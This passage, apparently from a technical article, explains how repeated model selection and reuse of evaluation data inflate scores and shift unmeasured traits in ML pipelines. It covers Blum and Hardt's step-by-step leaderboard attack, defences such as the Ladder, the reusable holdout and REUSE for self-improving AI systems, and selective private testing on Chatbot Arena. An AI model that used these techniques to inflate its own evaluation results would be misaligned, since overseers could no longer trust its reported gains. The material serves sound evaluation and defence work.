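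The release choice contributes almost half of the total even though it has only two candidates. Because c(N) changes slowly with N, a choice between two very different models by a metric that strongly favors the trait can add more than a search over dozens of similar models. The largest search may therefore not be the main source of a drift, and a team investigating one may need to check its smaller choices too.

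Measuring accuracy more precisely increases the drift from each choice. The ρ in the formula is the trait's correlation with the *measured* score, which includes chance error. In the running example, real differences make up a third of the variance in scores on 1,000 questions, so a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52 between the trait and true accuracy. With 4,000 questions, real differences make up two thirds of the variance, ρ rises to 0.42, and each choice moves the trait by 0.75σ instead of 0.53σ. The real gain in accuracy rises in the same proportion, from 0.51 to 0.72 points. In both cases the trait drifts about 1σ for every real point of accuracy gained, and the team can change that rate only by changing the metric or the candidates.

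Under successive filters the trait moves less. If the team halves a pool of 16 four times by the same score, it ends with the model that had the best score from the start, and the shift is 0.53σ, the same as for a single choice. If it uses four unrelated metrics, each with a correlation of 0.3 with the trait, the shift is 0.81σ. (The survivors of the four rounds average 0.76, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.56 standard deviations above the others they competed with, on the metric of that round. These add up to 2.71, and 0.3 × 2.71 = 0.81.)

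Four overlapping metrics should give something between 0.53σ and 0.81σ, but the exact gain is harder to calculate because each filter changes the pool for the next. Keeping the better half of a large pool reduces the standard deviation of the score to 0.6 of its original value, and also reduces the spread of anything correlated with the score. William Cochran's *Improvement by Means of Selection* (1951) analyzes two-stage selection, and Cunningham's *Multi-Stage Index Selection* (1975) gives breeders the general algebra for adjusting later stages for the effects of earlier ones. A team with 16 candidates can simulate the selection instead of using the algebra.

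### Sixty-four candidates that act like thousands

The trait in the example moves by about one standard deviation because it correlates weakly with the metric. The metric itself moves much further if all four choices share it. In *The power of selection*, a blog post prompted by questions about selecting genomes, tsvibt (2022) considers a total of k equal and independent normal parts, each with a standard deviation 1/√k of the total's. Picking the best of n versions of every part puts the total k × c(n)/√k, or √k × c(n), standard deviations above average. For four parts and 16 versions of each, that is 2 × 1.77, or 3.53. A trait with a correlation of 0.3 with the total moves 30 percent as far, which is the 1.06 from before.

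How many candidates would a single choice need to select this hard? Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for 2 to 100 million draws:

c(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

It gives 1.77 for N = 16, as it should, and reaches 3.53 at about N = 2,800. So picking the best of 16 candidates four times is about as strong a selection as picking the best of 3,000 independent draws once, although the team has scored only 64 candidates.

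If the effects add, the four winners together form the best-scoring of the 65,536 possible combinations, so the team has in effect searched all of them. But the combinations share parts, so the best of them is less extreme than the best of 65,536 independent models, which would be at 4.3 standard deviations by the same formula.

How far a fixed budget of 64 evaluations goes depends on how the team divides it:

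| Choices × candidates | Shift in the metric, in σ of one choice | Shift in standard deviations of the unselected total | Independent draws that select as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 2.3 | 2.34 | 64 |
| 4 × 16 | 7.1 | 3.53 | 2,800 |
| 16 × 4 | 16.5 | 4.12 | 30,000 |
| 32 × 2 | 18.1 | 3.19 | 840 |

*Multi-Stage Bean Machine Visualization*, an interactive simulation in which the winner of each stage becomes the starting point of the next, shows the same effect with falling balls. According to its commentary, the result grows logarithmically with the number of samples in a single stage but linearly with the number of stages, and is most extreme when there are so many stages that each compares just two samples. Two-sample stages do produce the largest absolute shift (second column), but 16 choices among four candidates each produce the largest shift relative to the spread expected from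 random picks, because every additional choice also widens that spread. In a training pipeline, a long series of small decisions between the current model and one alternative can therefore amount to very strong selection, even though each decision alone selects only weakly (c(2) is 0.56).

Adding expected values gives the correct expected total. tsvibt first added medians and got totals that were too low, because the maximum of a sample is skewed to the right. For 16 candidates, the median is 1.72 and the mean is 1.77. If the parts are unequal, each contributes c(n) times its standard deviation. One general formula in the post uses the variance instead, but the worked examples correctly use the standard deviation.

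Selection adds up only if there is fresh variation at each choice. In recurrent selection, where the best plants of one cycle become the parents of the next, breeders can use up the differences they select on. *Principles of Cultivar Development* (2024), a plant-breeding textbook, describes the ideal as a population that improves without losing the genetic variability needed for further selection. Training pipelines avoid this problem as long as each choice varies something different, as when a team searches over learning rates after settling the mixture. Repeated rounds of the same choice, such as the three rounds in which the Olmo team revised its mixture, are closer to the breeder's case because later candidates will often resemble the previous winner. σ is then smaller, which reduces both the gain and the drift.

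### What survives the next training run

A candidate can win because it is better, because it was lucky or because the metric overstates its quality. How much of each advantage remains in the final model depends on what the team carries forward from one choice to the next.

When a training run goes well by luck, the gain is in the model's parameters. A team therefore keeps at least part of that gain if it continues from the winning checkpoint, but loses it if it trains a new model. This happens, for example, when a team uses small models to pick a data mixture and then trains a large model on it.

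Luck with the questions, by contrast, can persist through retraining, because it can favor the setting that the team keeps. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions happens to contain a larger share of chemistry than the full range of questions it stands for. A model trained on a mixture heavy in chemistry texts will do well on it, and so will a new model trained on the same mixture. The team can find out that this advantage was partly luck only by testing on new questions. Systematic error, such as a metric's bias toward long answers, remains even with new questions.

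| Why the candidate won | The team retrains with the chosen setting | The team continues from the chosen checkpoint | The team scores the result on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in one training run | Lost | Remains, at least in part | Still counts if the parameters kept it |
| Luck with the questions | Can remain | Can remain | Disappears |
| Systematic error | Remains | Remains | Remains |

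In the running example, the winner of each choice scores about 1.5 points above the average candidate, of which 0.5 points are real and the rest is luck with the questions. The four recorded gains add up to 6.1 points, but the real gain is 2.0. If every choice uses fresh questions, the final model's winning score is only 3.1 points above the start, because it includes luck from only the last choice. If all four choices use the same questions, that score can also include some of the earlier luck.

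The trait formula needs the same correction. If the trait and the score both vary with the random seed, part of ρ comes from the seed, and the shift it produces will disappear when the model is retrained with a new one. If half of the covariance between the trait and the score comes from the seed, retraining removes half of the shift, so a choice that appeared to move the trait by 0.53σ really moved it by about 0.26σ. To separate the seed's contribution from the setting's, a team has to train at least some of its settings more than once.

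### When the effects do not add

The value of a data mixture can depend on what the team decides afterwards, so the effects of successive choices can't always be added up. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They describe how, at AI companies, a data team compares data recipes on small models, all with the same hyperparameters, and hands the best recipe to a training team, which then tunes the hyperparameters for it. That tuning can remove the advantage that led the data team to choose the recipe.

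In their clearest case, Wang and colleagues compare DCLM, a public collection of web text, with a version from which they had removed repeated passages more strictly. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each at two similar, typical learning rates, with three random seeds. DCLM gave the better model at the lower rate, by both validation loss and average accuracy on five benchmarks, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the higher rate. They suggest that text with more repetition does better with smaller learning rates.

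A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how such a reversal can happen. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

change in loss = −η × a + ½ × η² × b

Here *a* measures how well the training step's direction matches the direction that would lower the validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves upward along the step. In an invented example, one recipe has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 4. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0088. At η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.06 and the second by 0.07. The second recipe does better above η = 0.05 because the first recipe's sharper curvature then outweighs its better direction.

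Such a flip can make the pipeline miss its best combination even if neither team makes a mistake. Suppose mixture A scores 71.0 at the default learning rate and mixture B scores 70.5, while at a higher rate A drops to 70.4 and B rises to 71.5. The data team picks A. The training team then tries both rates on A and correctly keeps the default, so the pipeline finishes at 71.0 and nobody trains B at the higher rate.

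To find out how often the order changes, Wang and colleagues compared 23 recipes. Ten varied the domains of one collection, three were well-known web collections, six used different amounts of text that a quality filter had ranked low, and four differed in how strictly they removed repetition. For each recipe, they trained small models at various learning rates, and larger models of up to one billion parameters with hyperparameters tuned for that recipe. They did more than 20,000 training runs in total. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, and on many kinds of text it was near zero or negative.

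The trait formula can estimate how much gain is lost by picking recipes with small models, taking the quality of the tuned large model as the trait. The best of 23 recipes should be about 1.93σ better than the average one. If the rank correlation of 0.75 behaves like an ordinary correlation, picking by small models gets 1.93 × 0.75, or 1.45σ, so at least a quarter of the possible gain is lost. Training a shortlist at full scale recovers some of that gain, but Wang and colleagues found that the best recipe on a short list could still have a validation loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe overall.

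They fix this by training the small models with a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. The models come out worse, but the curvature term almost vanishes and the ranking becomes stable. The rank correlation with the tuned larger models rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model they tried, which yields 1.77σ by the same estimate. They also prove, for a kind of network simple enough to analyze mathematically, that a wide enough model with a low enough learning rate ranks two data sets in the same order as an infinitely wide one.

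This fix takes few resources and is probably worth using, with two reservations. First, the tests cover only models of up to one billion parameters that see each text once, whereas the Olmo team and others repeat their best data. Second, at a very low learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. If a team has chosen its validation text badly, a more faithful ranking also carries more of that systematic error into the large model.

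Wang and colleagues regard the low learning rate as a stopgap and argue that teams should eventually optimize data and hyperparameters together. For 16 mixtures and 16 settings, a full joint search would take 256 training runs, compared with 32 for two separate searches. A team could instead keep the best three mixtures and try each at four learning rates, which would take 12 additional runs. In the example above, this would have found B with the higher rate.

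The shift in an unmeasured trait can depend on later settings, just as the score does. A mixture that makes answers longer at one learning rate may lengthen them less, or even shorten them, at another, and two settings that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. The sum of c(N) × ρ × σ is therefore a forecast, which a team can test by measuring the trait in the finished model and in a few models built from randomly picked candidates. A mismatch larger than chance would explain is a sign that the choices interact.

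## Reusing the same evaluation data for several choices

The formulas for the winner's overstatement assume that the candidates exist before anyone looks at the evaluation questions. In the running example, this is true within one choice. It stops being true if the next choice uses the same 1,000 questions, because all 16 hyperparameter candidates then train on the mixture that scored best on those questions. Judging candidates on an evaluation set whose earlier results helped shape them is *adaptive reuse*, which statisticians study under the name adaptive data analysis.

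### Why the usual guarantee fails

If somebody fixed a candidate in advance, the evaluation questions are a random sample like any other, and the candidate's score is probably close to its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, makes this precise for *k* candidates and *n* questions:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 questions and a 5 percent risk of failure, the margin ε is 4.3 points for one candidate, 6.3 for 64 and 7.9 for 6,400. Going from 64 candidates to 6,400 widens the margin by only 1.6 points, so even a very large search looks safe.

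The inequality requires every candidate to be independent of the questions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) define each candidate in the adaptive case as a function of all earlier candidates and their scores. Those scores depend on which questions were sampled, so the new candidate depends on the questions too.

Blum and Hardt show how badly this can go with an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no questions. The attacker has no model and cannot see the answers:

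1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that scored 50 percent or more.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

With 1,000 questions, each kept list matches the hidden answers 51.3 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than chance. A majority vote over many such lists matches them more often still. The table gives the expected scores; the true accuracy is 50 percent in every case.

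| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0 | 57 |
| 400 | 54.7 | 64 |
| 1,600 | 55.3 | 76 |

The middle column shows the ordinary winner's curse, which barely grows. The majority vote inflates the score far more, because the attacker uses the same scores to build one new candidate. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. The final list of answers scored well above chance on those 4,000 and stayed at about 50 percent on the other 8,000. Reporting fewer digits hardly helps, since Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 3.2 points for 1,000 questions.

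Developers combine changes that scored well separately, much as the attack combines random answers. A team might try 40 small changes to a data mixture, keep the 20 that raised the benchmark average, and put all of them into the next mixture. If none of the changes made a real difference, this works the same way as the attack, and the combined mixture could score higher than any single change did without being better.

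### How much the feedback can reveal

The possible damage depends on how much the feedback reveals about the particular questions in the set. Daniel Russo and James Zou put this into a formula in 2016:

bias ≤ σ × √(2I/n)

The bias is the average amount by which the selected candidate's score exceeds its true accuracy. σ describes the spread of results on a single question, and 0.5 is a safe value when every answer is either right or wrong. *I* is the mutual information between the selection and the evaluation results, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. For a choice among N candidates, *I* is at most ln N.

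In the running example, choosing one of 16 candidates reveals at most ln 16, or 2.77, nats of information about the evaluation data, so the bias is at most 0.5 × √(2 × 2.77/1,000), or 3.7 points. The overstatement for 16 independent, equally good candidates was 2.6 points, so the bound is loose but roughly the right size.

Information adds up over choices, so four picks reveal at most 4 × 2.77, or 11.1, nats. The bound grows with the square root of the information, so it doubles to 7.4 points instead of quadrupling. A single pick from all 65,536 possible combinations has the same bound.

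These figures hold only if the people designing the next candidates learn nothing except which candidate won. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so a team that sees all 16 scores may learn up to 16 × ln 1,001, or about 110 nats. The bound is then 23.5 points after one choice and 47 after four. No ordinary team would get close to these bounds, but the difference shows why it matters whether a dashboard displays every score or only the winner.

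Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, asked whether a better way of answering questions could remove the errors caused by reusing data. A program holds *n* examples and answers an analyst's questions about the population they came from, such as how often a given model is right. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, plain averages over the examples are accurate for a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*. If the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, no program that runs in a reasonable time can stay accurate on more than about *n*³ questions. This limit assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptography relies on them.

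The proof constructs an analyst who recovers the hidden examples one by one, with about n² questions for each, using an existing code for tracing leaked copies of digital content. Once the analyst knows nearly all the examples, they can easily find a question for which those examples give a misleading answer. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n² questions in total, which roughly matches the best efficient method known.

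For 1,000 examples, n² is a million. A pipeline that scores 64 candidates is making far fewer queries than that, and its developers are not trying to reconstruct the test. The result matters more for automated searches that run for months and for public leaderboards. It also rules out a universal fix, so practical methods have to use more data, answer less precisely or answer fewer questions.

### New questions for every choice

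The simplest protection is to divide the evaluation questions into as many parts as there are choices and use each part for only one choice. Every candidate is then independent of the questions used to grade it, and the ordinary formulas apply again.

Using separate questions for each choice makes each measurement less precise. Suppose the team in the running example has 4,000 questions. If it splits them into four sets of 1,000, the total real gain is 2.0 points, as before. If all four choices share the 4,000 questions, and the reuse does no further harm, the gain is 2.9 points. The final score would then overstate the model by up to 1.4 points, if the luck from all four choices survives, but the model would be better than the one chosen with split sets.

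So splitting the data among the choices often leads to worse choices. A team that mainly wants a good model may do better to use one large set for all the choices and keep a separate holdout for the final measurement. The holdout also has to be fairly large. If the first and last models differ on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the measured total gain is 1.4 points with 1,000 questions and 0.7 points with 4,000.

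New questions take time to write, and they must come from the same source as the old ones for the scores to be comparable. The team can still add a retired evaluation set to its development data, which it may inspect freely.

### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to use one holdout many times in *Science* in 2015. Their method needs two sets from the same source, a development set that the team sees freely and a holdout that only a program can read. When the team asks for a candidate's score, the program does the following:

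1. It computes the score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the development score.
3. Otherwise it reports the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the team isn't overfitting, the program only confirms what the team could already compute, so the team learns very little about the holdout. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about people. As Hardt and Ullman explain, it randomizes the answers so that nobody can detect whether any single record was in the data. If the team can't tell whether a particular question is in the holdout, it can't tune its model to that question.

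The reusable holdout is not very sensitive to the small differences that matter in a training pipeline. With 1,000 questions in each set, the two scores of one candidate differ by chance with a standard error of 2.05 points. The threshold would have to be about 4 points to avoid constant false alarms, so the program would miss an overstatement of 2 points. With 100,000 questions in each set, the threshold could be about 0.4 points. The method therefore suits large sets of automatically graded examples, such as text for measuring validation loss, much better than a benchmark of a thousand exam questions.

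### The Ladder

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy for leaderboards, answers only one question: what is the best score so far? It works as follows:

1. Score the new candidate.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than a set margin, report the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise report the old best score again.

A candidate that fails to improve on the best score therefore reveals almost nothing, not even how far it fell short. In the attack with 400 random lists, on average fewer than seven would set a new record, even if no minimum margin were required, so the attacker would have about seven useful lists instead of 200.

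Blum and Hardt count the possible histories of feedback in their proof. Scores run from 0 to 100, so with a margin of one point the leaderboard can report at most about 100 improvements, and its feedback doesn't change between them. This limits the number of candidates that could ever come up, so Hoeffding's inequality can cover all of them at once. With *k* submissions, the worst-case error grows like the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(k/n).

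However, with 64 candidates and a margin of one point, the theorem requires about 5.2 million questions to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the reported best score is within two points of the truth. Real benchmarks are far smaller, so for them the theorem explains why the method helps but doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt replace the fixed margin with one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the old best, computed question by question. If the two differ on 10 percent of 1,000 questions, the margin is √(0.1/1,000), or one percentage point. For neighboring checkpoints that differ on 2 percent, it is 0.45 points. A candidate that is only as good as the old best still passes about one time in six. The Ladder therefore slows the growth of the overstatement but doesn't prevent false improvements, which are accepted changes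 that bring no gain on a holdout.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on the website Kaggle, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the original ones, with a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm, while the evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the artificial attack.

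The Ladder is less effective when several people use it separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds M accounts, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Four teams that each keep their own best score on the same questions face a similar problem. A pipeline with one common metric should therefore keep a single record of the best score for all its choices.

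### REUSE

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut the feedback further with REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves or to other software. In every round, a proposer generates up to K candidates, and REUSE compares each with the current system on the same fixed evaluation set. The proposer learns only whether REUSE accepted a candidate and, if so, which one.

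REUSE compares each candidate with the current system using a sign test. It counts the questions that only the candidate gets right and those that only the current system gets right, and ignores the rest. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these disagreements. REUSE accepts it only if winning so many would be extremely unlikely by chance. If several candidates qualify, REUSE takes the one with the largest gain.

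How unlikely depends on an error budget α, the risk of accepting even one false improvement in the whole run. Because the proposer sees only decisions, each possible history of decisions leads to a definite set of next candidates, which nobody needed the evaluation questions to determine. REUSE can therefore treat adaptive reuse as an ordinary problem of testing many fixed candidates, provided that it counts every history that could have occurred. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances, each comparison gets the share

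δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place *p* acceptances among the earlier rounds. The first two factors divide the budget over rounds and numbers of acceptances, so that the shares never add up to more than α.

Suppose α = 0.05, each round has eight candidates, and two candidates have been accepted before round 10. Those acceptances could have fallen in 36 pairs of rounds, and each could have gone to any of eight candidates, which makes 36 × 64, or 2,304, possible histories. With eight candidates to test after each history, there are 18,432 possible comparisons. Each comparison's share of α is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 18,432), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. REUSE assigns half of that share to the sign test and half to a lower bound for the size of the gain, so the sign test must reach a significance level of about one in a billion.

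If the candidate and the current system disagree on 200 of 2,000 questions, the candidate has to win 143 of them. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level would require 113. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect:

smallest gain ≈ √(2d × ln(2/δ)/n)

where *d* is again the share of questions on which the two systems differ. For *d* = 10 percent and the threshold just calculated, the smallest gain is 4.5 points with 2,000 questions and 2.0 points with 10,000. Detecting the running example's average real gain of 0.5 points would take about 166,000 questions, compared with roughly 11,000 for an even chance of passing the ordinary test.

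The threshold is less strict if the team uses development data to pick one candidate before using the evaluation set. K is then 1, and the team counts only the rounds that use the evaluation set. For the fourth such test after two acceptances, the smallest gain falls to 3.2 points with 2,000 questions and 1.4 points with 10,000.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, if the threshold rises much more slowly than theirs as acceptances accumulate, a proposer that learns only whether each proposal was accepted can get a false improvement accepted with near certainty. Their construction is artificial, but it shows that a much more lenient rule of this kind could not offer the same guarantee against every proposer.

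The guarantee also has two conditions that a pipeline can easily break. The evaluation set must be independent of the development data and the starting system, which rules out benchmarks that have leaked into the training text. Nobody who designs candidates may see the scores. Even if both conditions hold, REUSE protects only against chance error, not systematic error in the metric.

#### An experiment with 200 rounds

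Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task far smaller than training a language model. The task was to tune a classifier that uses terrain and soil measurements to predict whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a language model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. They repeated this with 30 random seeds for each rule and each size of evaluation set, and measured every accepted change on a holdout of 50,000 examples.

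The plain rule, best-of-8, accepts the candidate with the largest gain on the evaluation set. The Elite rule accepts changes the same way but edits one of the four best systems found so far. The optimism gap in the table is the final gain on the reused set minus the gain on the holdout.

| Rule | True gain, n = 2,000 (points) | Accepted changes per run, n = 2,000 | False improvements, n = 2,000 | Optimism gap, n = 2,000 (points) | True gain, n = 10,000 (points) | False improvements, n = 10,000 |
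|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 19.2% | 0.43 | 7.19 | 16.7% |
| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 20.7% | 0.47 | 6.85 | 14.4% |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 2.1% | 0.31 | 7.23 | 1.2% |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0% | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0% |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0% | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0% |

Up to a fifth of the changes accepted without error control brought no gain, while all 274 changes accepted with REUSE brought one. These shares are uncertain because a true gain of a few hundredths of a point can easily measure as zero or less on 50,000 examples, so some of the "false" improvements may have been real but tiny.

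The experiment's PACE-style and Bonferroni-style rules are simplified versions of two earlier methods, PACE and SGM, so their figures shouldn't count as results for those methods. PACE (Zayx Shawn, 2026) controls the risk of error for each decision and remains valid if the team looks at results as they come in. SGM (Xuening Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides one error budget over the whole run. According to Sun and colleagues, the guarantees of both methods assume that candidates are independent of the evaluation data, so neither covers adaptive reuse.

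#### What the tie implies

REUSE and best-of-8 ended with almost the same true gain, so the false improvements did no visible harm for someone who only wants the best final model. Most of them probably did little damage, since the worst single loss under best-of-8 was 0.89 points and later changes could make up for it. The proposer also had a limited set of settings to choose from, and no run of any rule except REUSE gained more than 7.44 points, which suggests that many runs reached the same ceiling.

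With 2,000 examples, REUSE and best-of-8 tied on average gain, but four of the 30 REUSE runs raised its average. Those four gained between 9.67 and 10.80 points, while the other 26 averaged only 6.54. The median gain was 6.9 points for REUSE and 7.2 for best-of-8. With only 30 seeds, it is hard to tell whether the four high runs were luck or an effect of the method.

REUSE also had the advantage of screening candidates on a development set of 20,000 examples before testing them. The other rules, like REUSE, showed the proposer results from that set, but they did not use it for screening. In ten additional runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run. Another version, which tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round, accepted 1.0 changes per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. Most of the progress therefore came from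 the development set, which was up to ten times as large as the evaluation set.

The same screening explains much of the lead over the Bonferroni-style rule. That rule tested up to eight candidates in every round, so it had to divide 0.05 by 1,600, leaving about 0.00003 for each test. If the first four screened candidates all pass, REUSE tests them at levels of about 0.006, 0.0007, 0.0002 and 0.00006. With the same screening, simply dividing the budget among a few planned tests might have done nearly as well, though without a guarantee against adaptive reuse.

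The error control does make the record trustworthy. Using only the 2,000 reused examples, REUSE could certify an average total gain of at least 3.1 points when the true gain was 7.0. With 10,000 examples, it could certify at least 5.3 points when the true gain was 7.2. It also reached its gain with 3 changes instead of 13, which leaves fewer chances for unmeasured traits to drift.

The optimism gap of best-of-8 was only 0.43 points, which is surprisingly small given that the method used every score for 200 rounds. Russo and Zou's bound would have allowed a bias of 33 points even if only the method's decisions had reached the proposer. This fits other evidence that reusing evaluation data usually does much less harm than the worst case. The bounds are still useful for comparing kinds of feedback, but they poorly predict how much a real team will overfit.

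### Which protection suits which choice

The strictest protection against overfitting to the evaluation data is rarely best for an early choice. Picking the wrong learning rate lowers the score by a fraction of a point, while a test that requires a two-point gain would reject nearly every real improvement. Early choices can share a large development set as long as later choices do not depend on its scores being accurate.

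| Choice | Protection | What the people or programs designing candidates see |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | A large shared development set, with some new questions for each round of revision | Development scores |
| Hyperparameters | A list of candidates fixed in advance, and shrinkage of the winner's score | Development scores |
| Checkpoint | The Ladder's margin of one standard error | The best score so far |
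| A long series of small automated changes | REUSE, after screening on development data | Accept or reject |
| Release | Questions that no earlier choice has used | Pass or fail |

If the team has a very large supply of text to score, it can use the reusable holdout instead of the shared development set to choose the mixture. Sharing a development set between the mixture and hyperparameter choices also leaves more evaluation questions for choosing the release, where an inflated score does the most damage because no later choice can correct it.

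REUSE makes sense only when the gains or the evaluation set are large. Before adopting it, a team can put its values of *d* and *n* into the formula for the smallest detectable gain. If the result is 3 points and typical improvements are half a point, the team should combine several changes and test them together.

A team can reuse a release set after a few failed attempts if the developers learn only that each model failed. Suppose the team trains a new model after each failure and releases the first one that passes. The fifth model then depends on the release set only through the fact that the first four failed, so the team could have fixed the whole sequence in advance. Ten attempts are therefore no riskier than ten ordinary candidates, and testing each at a level of 0.5 percent keeps the total risk of a false pass to at most 5 percent. But once the developers learn which questions a model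 got wrong, the set becomes development data, and the team needs a new release set for the next attempt.

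## How much overfitting has been found in practice

Studies from 2019 found that years of comparing models on the same public benchmarks had not produced the severe overfitting that is possible in theory. In theory, an attacker can use a few hundred scores on a 1,000-question benchmark to inflate the next score by more than ten points. Overfitting on that scale would make many published results worthless. Newer evidence, from a public leaderboard and from AI agents that run their own experiments, includes much worse cases than the 2019 studies found. In most of these cases, the developers or agents could do more than read scores.

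### Benchmarks that researchers reused for years

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, another standard image collection, by following the original procedures. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over.

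The second finding is the evidence against overfitting. If years of tuning had fitted models to the quirks of the old images, the gains from that tuning should have shrunk or vanished on new ones. When accuracy drops about equally for all models, the more likely explanation is that the new images are harder or differ in some other way. Such a drop doesn't change the models' ranking, so it matters mainly to someone who uses the old accuracy to predict accuracy on new images.

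In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues looked at over 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants in these contests see a public leaderboard while they work, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle entrants know that the separate test set decides who wins, so they have a good reason not to chase the public score, unlike a team whose manager looks only at the reused benchmark.

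Horia Mania and colleagues offered an explanation, also in 2019. Models in realistic workflows tend to make very similar predictions, and the more often they agree, the less overfitting can result from reusing a test set. This is consistent with the formula for the winner's overstatement, which gives a smaller value when the candidates differ on fewer questions.

Vitaly Feldman and colleagues added that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never when there are 1,000 options, so someone learns much less from the score of a random list of answers. These explanations are compatible, but both depend on the candidates and the questions, so neither is a reason to expect that reuse is harmless everywhere.

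### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which selection directly affected the published score. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses a statistical method to turn these votes into a score for each model. Singh and colleagues gathered data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

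"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few providers test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the Arena in one month before the release of Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 2.0 standard errors too high on average. Meta's variants probably differed in quality, so some of the winner's advantage may have been real.

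Similarity between models protects less against overfitting on the Arena than on ordinary benchmarks. Two nearly identical models will get nearly the same benchmark questions right, so luck with the questions shifts both scores by about the same amount. On the Arena, different voters judge each variant on different prompts, so two nearly identical models can get quite different scores.

The same providers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set made from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

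This second advantage is a real improvement rather than chance error. A model trained on Arena prompts gets better at answering them, and it would keep its lead with fresh voters. But fresh votes cannot establish whether the model has also become more useful for tasks that Arena users rarely bring.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to about three private variants at a time. With three equally good variants, the best score is on average only 0.85 standard errors too high. But a provider could still test nine batches of three, one after another, so publishing every score matters more. Readers could then count the candidates and shrink the winner's score accordingly.

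Singh and colleagues disclose that eight of the study's thirteen authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that the study began after they noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping an unreleased model anonymous. In a policy published in December 2024, the leaderboard's operators promised to sample models consistently, but Singh and colleagues report signs that the disparities continued.

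The findings are compatible with those of 2019. The older studies tested whether a ranking holds up on new data. The Arena ranking may compare one provider's best of 27 with another provider's only entry, which is unfair regardless of how the data are reused.

### Agents that see only scores

AI agents can now make many of the choices in a training pipeline. These agents are language models that write training code, run it, read the result and decide what to try next, without a person approving each step. An agent can make hundreds of attempts in the time a human team makes ten, so if reusing the same metric does harm, the harm should show up quickly in agents' work.

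Bertran and colleagues gave this job to Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, on eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, recognizing images, training a reward model and training a small language model. For each task, an agent called the explorer trained models one after another, sometimes several hundred, and saw only each model's validation score. It had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches. On all eight tasks, its validation score stayed close to its score on a holdout it never saw.

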